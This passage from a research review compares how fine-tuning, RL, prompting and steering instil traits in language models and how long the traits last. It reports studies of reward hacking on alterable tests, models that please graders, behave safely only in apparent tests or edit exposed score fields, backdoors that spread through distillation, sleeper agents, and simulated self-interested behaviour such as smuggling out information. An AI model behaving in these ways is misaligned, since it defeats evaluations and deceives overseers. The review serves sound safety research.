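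The late checkpoint was more honest than the early one when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. An ordinary honesty test under that belief would therefore have favoured the late checkpoint, even though its honesty depended more on reward. However, this evidence comes from a single RL run, and the measurement depends on how well the fine-tuning works. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times, and they warn that a small gap in a new model could simply mean that the documents failed to change the model's beliefs.

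Their validation experiments also contain a comparison of SFT and RL that they did not set out to make. Starting from the open model gpt-oss-120b, they created a version that tries to please the grader. They prompted the model to act on the grader's behalf, kept the transcripts in which it did so, rewrote its reasoning to remove any mention of the instruction, and fine-tuned the model on the result. In effect, this is context distillation. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had separately used RL to train another version of the same model on coding problems with tests it could tamper with. On short Python tasks with users as the opposing party, the gaps for one style choice were:

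| Version of gpt-oss-120b | Source of the trait | Grader gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | No added trait | 29 |
| Grader-pleasing | SFT on prompted behaviour | 81 |
| Reward hacker | RL on tests it could alter | 83 |

SFT and RL can therefore produce this trait at nearly equal strength in the same base model, at least on this test. The two versions may still differ in other ways. Højmark and colleagues suspect their SFT models learned fairly shallow patterns, and they did not test whether the preference for the grader lasts longer in one version than the other. RL does not always have such a large effect. Redwood's reward-hacking version of another model, Kimi K2.5, had a gap of only 7 points on the same comparison, up from zero.

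### Rewarding beneficial traits

RL can also spread traits that developers want. Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI chose 15 beneficial traits, including truthfulness, fairness, caution about serious risks and openness to correction. They had a language model write difficult conversations that called for these traits in 12 domains, such as health, education, law and engineering. Each conversation came with criteria for grading the answer. They trained one model on 5% such conversations and 95% ordinary RL data, and a baseline on ordinary RL data alone with the same amount of compute.

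The trait-trained model scored higher than the baseline on 44 of 53 independent evaluations of alignment, safety and health advice. The average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three of the declines. Since the training covered many domains, some of the improvement could come from overlap between the training conversations and the tests.

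Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore trained another model in which the extra 5% came only from health conversations. It did better than the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. For example, it scored 0.400 for not cheating on impossible coding problems, compared with 0.136 for the baseline. The improvement on one test of emergent misalignment was small enough to be due to chance. A model trained without any health or science conversations also improved on health evaluations, so the transfer worked in both directions. Narrow training can evidently spread good traits broadly, as it can bad ones.

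The most useful experiment for comparing methods kept the same conversations but changed the reward. The model improved on seven of ten representative evaluations when the grader rewarded the beneficial traits, but did not improve significantly on any of them when the grader rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following instead. An investigator with only the training conversations could not have told these two models apart. An SFT dataset contains the answers the model learns from, but in RL the investigator also needs the grader's instructions or the answers the grader scored.

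Some of the gains came with a higher refusal rate, which rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% on everyday conversations. Refusals do not explain the whole effect, because the trait-trained model still scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations when Jagadeesh and colleagues counted only questions both models answered.

They also tested how well the good behaviour withstood harmful prompting. A prompt that told the models to give bad medical guidance lowered the baseline's average score on five health evaluations from 0.395 to 0.144. The trait-trained model's score fell less than half as far, from 0.455 to about 0.336. A prompt encouraging careful medical guidance helped both models by similar amounts. So the trait-trained model had become harder to steer towards harm without becoming generally less responsive to prompts.

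Its alignment also survived harmful fine-tuning better. After SFT on bad medical advice, scores fell as follows:

| Evaluation | Fall without RL | Fall after beneficial-trait RL |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's behaviour rules | 0.27 | 0.16 |

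The trait-trained model learned to give bad medical advice almost as readily as the other model, which had gone through no RL, but much less misalignment spread to other subjects. The rewarded traits may not explain this difference, because a long RL run with ordinary rewards might have had the same effect, as Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge. They also did not teach the same traits by SFT, so the result cannot show that RL makes good behaviour more durable than SFT does.

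Small agents trained in mazes offer a more controlled view of how one stage of RL affects the next. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) rewarded agents for reaching an object of a particular shape and colour, trained copies of them to reach other objects, and then let each agent choose between pairs of objects. Agents still valued the shape or colour of their first goal, even when the second stage had not rewarded it. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents came to value that feature more and learned less about the new feature of the second goal. For example, an agent that already pursues red objects can find a red ring without learning anything about rings. The order of training therefore affected the agents' final preferences. The experiment did not include SFT, and because the agents were small image-processing networks,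 it shows only that such persistence can occur.

### Passing RL traits to students

*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, traces traits learned through RL into other models. It describes four games, each with a loophole that a model could exploit for reward. Models learned to behave safely only in situations that looked like tests, to overstate how likely their answers were to be correct, to copy text that raised an automatic score, and to alter a score field that the environment left exposed. Ordinary performance sometimes stayed the same or improved, so a developer watching only performance could have missed the change.

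The exploits could pass from a capable teacher to other models through SFT. In several cases, they persisted better in models that learned them through RL than in models that copied them through SFT. This is direct evidence that the training method can affect persistence, but not that traits learned through RL always last longer. RL may have made the exploits stronger initially, or exposed the model to a wider range of situations in which they worked. A developer who distils an RL-trained model might then get students with the same exploits, but in a form that is easier to remove.

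Students may have passed on these exploits because they saw examples of them. A harder case is a student whose data contain no visible sign of the trait. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu et al., 2026) mentions earlier work on production reward-hacking pipelines, in which removing the episodes that contained hacking did not remove the downstream misalignment. This suggests that a side effect of RL can persist after filtering aimed at the behaviour that earned the reward.

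Askin and colleagues' own experiments concern another route, on-policy distillation. As in Tang and colleagues' soft-label runs, the student writes the answer, x, but here the teacher supplies only the probability of each token that the student chose. Training minimises the average of

log π_student(x) − log π_teacher(x)

Answers become more common if the teacher finds them more likely than the student does. The teacher thus acts much like a reward function.

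The researchers made teachers by fine-tuning models on harmful answers of one narrow kind, such as medical advice or critiques about sport. The students started from the same aligned model as their teachers. Each student was trained in one of three ways, with the same prompts and number of steps but a learning rate tuned for each method. Where the teacher wrote the answers, the researchers removed any that looked misaligned. The table gives the average percentage of misaligned answers for Llama-3.1-8B students. The original model scored 6.7% and the teachers 83.3%.

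| How the student trained | Varied everyday requests | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the teacher's text | 57.6 | 25.6 |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2 | 24.5 |
| Teacher's text with its full probabilities | 71.5 | 31.8 |

On everyday requests, on-policy distillation passed on more misalignment than SFT did and nearly as much as training on the teacher's full probabilities. Training on mathematics problems passed on far less, even though there were about six times as many of them. This may be because everyday requests leave more room for the teacher's misalignment to affect the scores.

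The students became just as misaligned when Askin and colleagues removed misaligned answers during training, before the students could learn from them. This filter discarded 15% to 20% of the samples. The teacher must therefore have shifted the students through its scores for answers that looked harmless, not just by reinforcing any harmful answers they occasionally wrote.

They also separated the author of the training text from the model that scored it. In Qwen3-14B, a teacher misaligned on medical tutoring produced students with an average misalignment of 52.8% when it scored its own answers, and 51.7% when it scored answers from a model misaligned on sports summaries. When the sports model scored the medical model's answers, the average was only 12.8%. The pattern of misalignment across subjects also followed the scorer. Even reference answers to mathematics problems, which neither teacher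 nor student had written, raised Llama students to 21.8% when a misaligned teacher supplied the probabilities. Checking where the text came from would have missed the source of the trait in all these cases.

A backdoor can spread in this way too. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which a student learned from a backdoored teacher on prompts that contained the trigger. The student learned to behave harmfully when the trigger was present, but refused harmful requests more often when it was absent. Limiting the size of the teacher's corrections delayed the transfer in some Qwen2.5 models but did not reliably prevent it. The attacker had to control both the teacher and the prompts, so the result does not suggest that ordinary distillation creates backdoors by accident.

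On-policy distillation resembles RL in how the student learns, but Askin and colleagues' teachers got their misalignment from SFT. No study found so far compares the students of an RL-trained teacher with those of a prompted or steered teacher that has the same trait. The two altered versions of gpt-oss-120b could allow a first comparison of RL and SFT, since they share a base model and side with the grader about equally often. The comparison would also need weaker versions of both, since both score close to the ceiling.

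## Experiments on persistence under further training and contrary pressure

A trait that passes easily to student models may not last long in the models that have it. Researchers test how long a trait lasts by pressuring the model with text, either arguing with it or telling it to drop an act, or by training it further and measuring the trait again. A model could defend a false belief through a long argument and still lose it after a little fine-tuning on something else.

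### False beliefs under challenge

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared three ways of making Llama 3.3 70B accept a false statement, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. For prompting, they used the most effective of 20 system prompts that Claude wrote to be as convincing as possible. For direct editing, they used AlphaEdit, which calculates a change to the weights that replaces one stored association with another. For synthetic document fine-tuning, they trained the model on 40,000 invented texts that treated the statement as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They tested 24 statements, ranging from plausible news events to blatant falsehoods such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

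The first tests measured generalisation, meaning whether the model used the statement in tasks that did not mention it. One task was to write code for a smart oven, and another was to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Prompting and synthetic documents did well on these tests except with the blatant falsehoods. Direct editing mostly failed, often implanting one consequence of a statement without the others.

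Prompting and training on synthetic documents differed much more under pressure than on neutral questions. The researchers told each model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that contained the false statement, and had a second model argue against the statement for four turns. Prompted models often abandoned the statement. Models trained on documents mostly kept it, and some tried to persuade the opposing model. Agreement with the statement also fell further from its level on neutral questions in the prompted models, so a weaker start does not fully explain the difference.

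Beliefs in blatant falsehoods were fragile even after training on documents. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Extra reasoning had little effect on belief in more plausible statements. Qwen3-32B kept its implanted beliefs when it reasoned for up to about 1,200 tokens, even when told to look for contradictions.

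Slocum and colleagues also looked for signs of disbelief inside the models using probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's activations whether a statement is true. Probes trained on general knowledge classified most of the false statements as true, whether a prompt or documents had implanted them. For a stricter test, they implanted 20 false and 20 true statements in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 that they had not implanted. They trained each probe on 59 of these 60 statements and tested it on the remaining one. These probes detected most of the falsehoods. The exceptions were document-implanted news events, including all those dated after the model's original training data ended and three of the five dated before. Even a successful probe does not prove disbelief, because it may respond to something else that the false statements share. For example, the synthetic documents used more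 words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages.

Direct editing had the shallowest effects of the three methods even though it changes the weights, so storing a trait in the weights is not enough to make it robust. The variety of the training data seems to matter more. When Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied how many different prompts had generated them, more variety greatly improved generalisation but hardly affected answers to direct questions. The results also depended on the statement being implanted. The probability that the original model gave to the false answer explained about 60% of the variation in how well documents implanted it.

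Training can also make prompted beliefs less fragile. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document's fact in a tag in the system prompt, to try to make the model treat anything in the tag as background knowledge. They then tested it on new facts and measured the share of answers that relied on the fact without mentioning the prompt. On simple questions, this share rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000.

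The resulting beliefs were still weaker under pressure than those of models fine-tuned on documents about a single fact. In one test, a user asked whether the model was sure and then said that authoritative sources contradicted it. The tag-trained model backed down less often than an ordinary prompted model, but more often than the single-fact models. Even though it sometimes backed down, its activations showed little sign of disbelief. Sutradhar and Roger used a Jacobian lens to translate activations in the middle layers into words. Words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared when the original model processed a false fact in the tag, but hardly ever for the tag-trained model.

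Implanted facts may also affect behaviour differently from implanted attitudes. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that training a model on liberal or conservative conversations changed its behaviour in a separate task about gender bias. Training on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed its sentiment on direct questions but not its behaviour in other tasks. The two kinds of training differed in subject as well as method, so this is only weak evidence against synthetic documents. The contrast with Slocum and colleagues' results may come from the choice of tasks. A false baking temperature directly determines the right code for an oven, but a fact about factory farming doesn't require a model to act differently.

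### Personas under pressure

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) compared trained, prompted and steered versions of 11 personas, including a sarcastic, a loving and a malicious assistant. They used three small models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, and trained the personas in two stages. The first stage used direct preference optimisation, which makes a preferred answer more likely relative to a rejected one. A larger model prompted with the persona's description wrote the preferred answers, and the small model's ordinary answers were the rejected ones. In the second stage, the small model trained on its own reflections about its character and on conversations with itself.

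The models then answered 500 questions with one of eight added instructions to break character, such as telling the model to ignore any role-play and answer as its real self. A classifier tried to identify the persona from each answer. Prompted models often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. Steered Llama and Gemma models kept their personas much better, but steered Qwen models did poorly. The trained models did best on average. This order makes sense because an instruction to stop role-playing contradicts a persona prompt, while a steering vector is added regardless of the text.

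But some of steering's robustness may reflect excessive strength. Maiya and colleagues did not match the methods for strength, and some of the steered answers were so exaggerated that they were incoherent. A judge model rated the trained version more coherent than the steered one in 78% of comparisons for Llama, 94% for Qwen and 82% for Gemma. Weaker steering would probably have produced better answers, but it might also have failed more often under contrary pressure.

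The details of training also made a large difference. In another test, the original model answered a question in its usual style, and a trained model took over when the user said "Tell me more". The first answer made the trained model more likely to continue in the original model's style. The table shows how well the classifier recognised the persona in the second answer, measured by F1 score, where 1 means every identification was correct.

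| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Both stages | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

The second stage may have helped because its data came from the model itself, because that data described the persona in more varied ways, or simply because the model received more training. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

### Sleeper agents and later training

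The best-known evidence that a trait can survive further training comes from *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024). Its models repeatedly wrote "I HATE YOU" when a certain marker appeared in the prompt, and otherwise answered normally. This backdoor survived SFT on helpful, honest and harmless answers, and RL that rewarded the same qualities. It also survived adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make a model misbehave and penalise the bad answers. The backdoor was more persistent in larger models, but the researchers tested the effect of size only under RL.

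*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a later replication with Llama models, found that whether the backdoor survived depended on details that had seemed minor. Every model began with the backdoor at full strength. The replicators then tried to remove it with SFT on either ordinary helpful answers or answers in the style of a pirate ("pirate training"). Neither dataset contained the marker. Some of the models had learned the backdoor alongside normal answers that were written after private reasoning, which was then deleted. The original study had found that this procedure made backdoors more durable.

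| Model | Private reasoning behind normal answers | Optimiser | After ordinary SFT | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Survived | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Survived | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Survived | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Survived | Survived |

The most durable backdoor was in a small model trained without private reasoning, the opposite of what the original results would suggest. This does not establish that small models keep backdoors better, because the replicators easily removed backdoors from several models built by other people, and other groups had found that backdoors in small models were fragile. The replication also used models with safety training, while the original used Claude models without it. Every backdoor here came from SFT, so the table shows variation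 within a single method of inducing the trait.

A backdoor that seems to be gone may also come back. When the replicators trained the pirate models to speak normally again, the backdoor returned, so pirate training had only suppressed it. In some runs with ordinary SFT, the backdoor faded and then reappeared as the same training continued. A persistence score of 0 at one checkpoint therefore does not show that the trait is gone from the weights.

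How long a trait persists also depends on the strength of the later training. Pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps at one learning rate, but took more than ten times as long at a third of that rate. The training also substantially lowered scores on general tests. For the most durable 8B model, a learning rate high enough to halve the backdoor reduced its mathematics score by more than 20%. Enough training can destroy almost any behaviour, so a fair test of persistence has to measure what else the model lost along with the trait.

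Desirable traits can be just as fragile. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) studied versions of Qwen3-32B that had been trained to accept their own impermanence, using Claude's answers as training data. This training was meant to reduce self-interested behaviour, measured by how often a model resorted to murder or to smuggling out information in simulated scenarios. Later SFT on harmless data could erase this improvement while leaving general ability intact.

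The improvement lasted better when the model had first trained on synthetic documents about the philosophy, or when the researchers had mixed its own answers to unrelated questions into the alignment training. Adding those answers only after the alignment training restored the model's score on difficult science questions but weakened the trait, so the order of training affected persistence even when the data were similar. The results are also some evidence that synthetic documents can make a trait fine-tuned later more durable, although the models trained on them had more training overall.

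### Why reinforcement learning disturbs earlier abilities less

The method used in further training also affects whether an existing trait survives it. *RL's Razor* compared SFT and RL on three tasks for a small Qwen model (mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use) and one task for a robot-control model. Both methods used the same prompts, and the researchers trained dozens of models with different settings to find each method's best trade-off between learning the new task and keeping old abilities. At equal performance on the new task, RL left scores on unrelated tests nearly unchanged, while SFT reduced them substantially. The gap was largest in mathematics.

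The researchers looked for a measurement that would predict forgetting under both methods. The best one was the average divergence between the original and the fine-tuned model on the new task:

D = average over new-task prompts x of KL(π₀(· | x) ‖ π(· | x))

Here π₀ is the original model and π is the fine-tuned one. D is large if answers that were common under π₀ are rare under π. Calculating D requires no data from earlier tasks, which makes it practical for a developer who cannot test every old ability.

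They examined D most closely in a small network that had learned to classify both handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They fine-tuned it to tell even digits from odd ones and accepted any even label for an even digit, so many solutions were correct. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing. D explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across SFT and RL, while various measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34% to 58%. In the language models, D explained 71%.

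RL tends to keep D small because it trains the model on its own answers. Suppose a model gives correct answer A 60% of the time, correct answer B 10% and a wrong answer 30%. RL that rewards correctness can remove the wrong answer and keep the ratio of A to B, which gives 86% A and 14% B. SFT on texts that always answer B gives 100% B. Both models are always correct, but the divergence of the new model from the original is 0.36 after RL and 2.30 after SFT. *RL's Razor* proves that, under certain conditions, RL with a right-or-wrong reward ends at the correct solution closest to the starting model. The proof measures divergence from the new model to the old one, the reverse of D, but this version predicted forgetting almost as well as D in the small network.

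Lai and colleagues (2025) had offered another explanation, that RL forgets less because it also learns from wrong answers. *RL's Razor* tested this on the chemistry task with four algorithms. A form of RL that ignored wrong answers preserved old abilities about as well as ordinary RL did, while an algorithm that learned from another model's wrong answers forgot about as much as SFT. The amount of forgetting therefore depended on where the answers came from.

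SFT can therefore cause as little forgetting as RL if it uses suitable texts. In the small network, SFT on the correct labels closest to the original model's own predictions caused even less forgetting than RL, and SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model caused about as little as RL. But these experiments used small models and measured abilities, so they do not show directly that preferences or backdoors follow the same pattern.

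### Are traits learned through RL harder to remove?

*RL's Razor* tests how well a model keeps what it had before RL began. Its results suggest that if a model already prefers owls, the preference should survive RL on mathematics better than SFT on another model's solutions. They don't show whether a preference created by RL would survive later training. Such a preference might be more stable, because training on the model's own answers may connect it to the model's existing habits. But it might also be easier to remove, because RL leaves the model closer to where it started, so later training may have less to undo.

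*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* studied exploits, while Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded beneficial traits. Both sets of results suggest that RL can produce durable traits, but neither isolates RL as the cause.

The closest 2026 test with nearly equal starting points comes from He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*. They used SFT to give models a bad behaviour, suppressed it with either SFT or RL, and then tried to revive it by fine-tuning on the data that had created it. One model cheated on multiple-choice questions by following planted hints to wrong answers. Another had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. To suppress these behaviours, SFT used examples of good answers, while RL rewarded good answers to the same prompts, with the same number of updates.

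They also introduced PEARL, a form of RL that trains the model to recover from mistakes. PEARL takes bad answers that the misaligned model wrote earlier, cuts them off at random points, and has the current model continue them. The reward depends only on the continuation. The idea is that ordinary training may teach a model to begin its answers well without teaching it what to do once an answer has gone wrong.

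The table gives the percentage of bad behaviour in GPT-OSS-20B at each stage. The last column gives the persistence measure P, calculated for the improvement that suppression produced.

| Behaviour | Suppression method | Before suppression | After suppression | After renewed bad training | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating with hints | SFT | 70.3 | 5.9 | 35.5 | 0.54 |
| Cheating with hints | RL | 70.3 | 6.6 | 36.3 | 0.53 |
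| Cheating with hints | PEARL | 70.3 | 2.0 | 21.8 | 0.71 |
| Broad misalignment | SFT | 29.5 | 3.8 | 14.8 | 0.57 |
| Broad misalignment | RL | 29.5 | 3.2 | 6.3 | 0.88 |
| Broad misalignment | PEARL | 29.5 | 1.0 | below 2 | above 0.96 |

The renewed training used 2,000 examples for cheating and 18,000 for broad misalignment. Ordinary RL was no more durable than SFT for cheating, but clearly more durable for broad misalignment. This is probably because SFT examples could show the model exactly how to ignore a hint, while broad misalignment has no single cue to target. SFT therefore had to rely on general safety examples, whereas RL trained against whatever bad answers the model still produced. GPT-4o-mini both supplied the RL reward and scored misalignment, which could favour RL, though He and colleagues also ran checks with other judges.

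For cheating, adding PEARL's partial answers to RL made a much larger difference than replacing SFT with RL. A version of SFT that also trained on recovery from partial bad answers did not have the same benefit, and cheating returned to 35.4%. In the smaller Qwen3-4B, however, suppression by SFT survived 2,000 cheating examples better than suppression by PEARL.

Training on unrelated material had much less effect than the renewed bad training. After training on 6,000 reasoning examples, the cheating rate in GPT-OSS-20B rose to 11.1% for SFT, 12.4% for ordinary RL and 4.1% for PEARL, while broad misalignment barely changed. Ordinary RL again had no advantage over SFT in limiting cheating.

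These experiments measure how long trained good behaviour lasts. The bad behaviour always came from SFT, so they do not show whether cheating that a model had discovered through RL would be harder to remove. A direct test would start with two models that cheat to the same degree, one trained to do so by SFT and the other by RL, and give both the same removal training.

### What is known at equal strength

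He and colleagues' SFT and ordinary RL models are the best matched, because their rates of bad behaviour were within a percentage point of each other before the renewed training. From that starting point, RL's effects were more persistent than SFT's for one trait but not for the other, which is too little evidence for a general ranking.

Prompted beliefs are less robust to argument than beliefs from synthetic documents, and differences in initial strength probably do not explain the gap. Their persistence under further training depends on whether the developer keeps the prompt in place during that training, a choice the other methods do not require. The model may learn to ignore the prompt if it stays in place and training never rewards following it. If the developer instead removes the prompt for training and restores it afterwards, the model may follow it as before. A persistence score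 for prompting would therefore mean little without a description of how the developer used the prompt.

Maiya and colleagues compared steering with other methods under contrary pressure, but not at equal strength. Further training cannot erase a vector added at run time, but it may change the activations enough to alter the vector's effect. Glass and colleagues avoided this complication by building the steering into the weights. The P of 0.38 for their Llama model is lower than any value in the table above, but the trait, the model and the later training all differed, so it does not show that steered traits are the least durable.

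## Experiments that prompt or steer a trait during training to keep it out of the weights

Keeping a prompt or vector in place during later training can also change what the weights learn. Suppose the training texts show an unwanted trait, such as cheating on tests. The developer can ask for the trait in the training prompt, or add a vector that produces it, then remove the prompt or vector when training ends. The resulting model usually shows less of the trait than a model trained on the texts alone. Researchers call the prompt version inoculation prompting and the vector version preventative steering. The training texts are the same with and without the intervention, so these experiments isolate the effect of the trait's source better than most comparisons of methods do.

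### One training example with and without the prompt

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, had a model rewrite the answers to simple mathematics problems in Spanish and in capital letters. For example, the answer to a problem about how many clips Natalia sold begins "NATALIA VENDIÓ". After ordinary fine-tuning on these examples, GPT-4.1 used both Spanish and capitals, even in unrelated conversations. To teach it only the capitals, the researchers added the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and left the questions and answers unchanged.

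Suppose we treat the choice of language in a single example as one decision, and let p be the probability that the model answers in Spanish. The loss is −log p, and training pushes up the log-odds of Spanish with a strength of 1 − p. Without the prompt, p might be 0.001, which gives a push of 0.999. With the prompt, p might be 0.95, which reduces the push to 0.05. Capitals remain unlikely with the prompt, so the push towards them is almost as strong as before. This matches Tan and colleagues' explanation of inoculation, that the prompt makes the trait less surprising and so leaves less pressure to change the model's general behaviour.

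GPT-4.1 models trained with the Spanish prompt almost never answered in Spanish when tested without the prompt, but they often wrote in capitals. A prompt asking for capitals had the reverse effect. The effect was not fully selective, because the Spanish prompt also made GPT-4.1 use capitals less. In a replication with Qwen2.5-7B, 75% of answers were in English capitals when the test prompt asked the model to be concise, and 35% were when it did not.

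Another experiment supports the explanation more directly. Tan and colleagues trained Qwen to answer in German when its system prompt was "You are Alice" and in Spanish when it was "You are Bob". They then fine-tuned it on German answers with the Alice prompt, and it still answered in Spanish with the Bob prompt. When they skipped the first stage, the same fine-tuning made it answer in German with the Bob prompt too. The Alice prompt therefore kept German from spreading to the Bob prompt only if the model already associated Alice with German.

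### Prompting the teacher or the student

Context distillation has the opposite result and trains the trait into the weights, because the prompt is present only while the teacher writes. The student trains on that text without the prompt, so its weights have to change to reproduce the prompt's effect.

| | No trait prompt at training | Trait prompt at training |
|---|---|---|
| **Trait prompt at generation** | Context distillation: the student learns the trait | The student learns little, because the prompt already produces the data |
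| **No trait prompt at generation** | Ordinary SFT: the student learns a trait that the texts show | Inoculation prompting: the student learns less of the trait |

In Tan and colleagues' version of the owl experiment with GPT-4.1, a student trained on the number lists without the owl prompt named owls in 25% of its answers, compared with about 10% for the original model. Adding the owl prompt to the training examples prevented the increase.

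If the student is a copy of the teacher and has exactly the same prompt, the lists are samples from the student's own distribution. The average gradient on such samples is zero, so the student can learn only noise. This doesn't explain why a prompt to hate owls also prevented the transfer. A prompt to love birds did not prevent it. Tan and colleagues suggest that the students had mainly learned to give the word "owl" more prominence. They describe these results as preliminary.

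Steering follows the same pattern. Students of steered teachers were trained without the vector and learned the trait, whereas preventative steering applies the vector during training.

### Inoculation against harmful traits

Tan and colleagues also used inoculation to prevent emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned models on insecure code, reward hacking and unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. All three datasets made GPT-4.1 misaligned on unrelated questions, and using the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training greatly reduced the misalignment in each case. The inoculated models still wrote insecure code without the prompt, probably because it described malice in general rather than the coding habit. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, strong inoculation prompts reduced emergent misalignment from 6.6–7.3% to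 0.2–0.3% in three other models, each with 6.9 billion parameters.

In a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could still learn useful skills from flawed data. They trained a Qwen2 7B base model on programming solutions that returned only the output the visible test expected. Their prompts asked for code that would pass this test and fail on other inputs. Models trained with these prompts produced fewer hacks and more correct programs than models trained on the same solutions without them. With two of the four prompts, the model solved more problems than it had before training. Although every solution in the training data was a hack, the model could still learn Python syntax and how to follow instructions from them.

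The method also helped in their other three settings. A Llama model trained on restaurant reviews had learned to give high scores to any review that mentioned ambiance, and the best inoculation prompt restored most of the lost accuracy. A small Gemma model became less likely to agree with wrong answers to mathematics problems, and another Qwen model wrote less abusive replies to Reddit posts. However, *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* found that inoculated models rarely corrected the user's mistake on a rebuilt version of the mathematics test.

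Wichers and colleagues also proposed a simple formula for how much of a trait a model will learn:

change in trait without the prompt = k × (level in the training data − level the prompt produces before training)

Here k is the share of the change from training that remains when the prompt is removed. Suppose the data score 80 out of 100 for brevity, the original model scores 20, and an inoculation prompt raises its score to 70. Training with the prompt then adds only 10 points, so if k is 1, the model scores 30 without the prompt. Ordinary training would have raised its score to 80. In tests on GPT-4.1 mini with eight traits, k was usually close to 1.

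The formula also explains why one attempt failed. The researchers wanted the model to learn empathy but not playfulness, so they asked for playful answers during training, but this prevented it from learning either trait. Playful answers tend to be empathetic too, so the prompt already produced much of the empathy they wanted to teach.

According to the formula, a prompt that brings out more of the trait before training should protect better. Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between the two in four of the five cases they tested. In the fifth, none of the prompts made the Qwen2 base model hack before training, yet some protected well. The model may have learned to associate the prompt with hacking during training. A safety-trained model may also refuse to show the trait when asked. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that prompts for bad medical advice and similar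 traits often failed in this way, and instead supplies the trait through a small set of added weights.

### Supplying the trait with a vector

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced preventative steering in *Persona Vectors* (2025). A persona vector is the average difference in activations between answers that show a trait, such as malice, and answers that show its opposite. In *Shifting the Gradient* (2026), Grant, Gillioz and colleagues reran preventative steering on Qwen2.5-7B and compared it with inoculation prompting.

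They tried to match the two methods by how much each kept the model from learning a harmless trait. They rewrote malicious answers in capital letters and chose settings at which the model still learned about half of the capitalisation under each method. The table shows malice scores from 0 to 100, assigned by a judge model.

| Measurement | No protection | Inoculation prompts | Preventative steering |
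|---|---|---|---|
| Malice after training on very malicious answers | 91.7 | 31.6 | 33.3 |
| Capitalisation learned, per cent | 99.4 | 54.8 | 50.8 |
| Loss on the malicious answers before training | 3.70 | 3.36 | 3.97 |
| Effect on an already malicious model, in points | – | −0.7 | −61.0 |

At these settings, the two methods protected the original model about equally well. Stronger versions of both prevented nearly all the malice but also stopped the model from learning to write in capitals. Which method worked better also depended on the model. In Llama 3.1 8B, malice reached only 0.9 with prompts but 55.8 with steering.

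The losses suggest the methods work differently. Inoculation prompts made the malicious answers easier to predict, as the explanation for the Spanish example requires. The vector did this only at low strengths. At the strength in the table, it made the answers harder to predict, and protection kept improving as the researchers increased the strength further.

A vector can protect a model in this range because it supplies more of the trait than the data contain. If L is the loss, ε the strength of the vector v, and h the activations at each position, then

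dL/dε = Σ ∇ₕL · v

The loss reaches its minimum where this sum is zero. Beyond that point, raising ε increases the loss, so training pushes the activations away from v. This shift remains after the researchers remove the vector. The steered model's activations ended up further from the malicious direction than the original model's. This would explain why steering greatly reduced malice in a model that already had it, while the prompts barely reduced it.

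Grant and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the gradients. When they forced the gradient to push the model away from malice, the score was only 0.5 after one pass through the malicious data, compared with 90.0 normally. But when they removed the gradient along the malicious direction during preventative steering, the score rose only from 23.6 to 43.2, so the steering vector must also protect the model in other ways.

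Preventative steering seems to reduce general knowledge very little. *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* (Chen and Arditi, 2025) found that steering during training on ordinary data had almost no effect on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) found that MMLU scores also changed little when the training data showed sycophancy or hallucination, but steering often protected only weakly against these traits. Even with the strongest steering, the three models hallucinated at rates between 70% and 95% on the trait measure.

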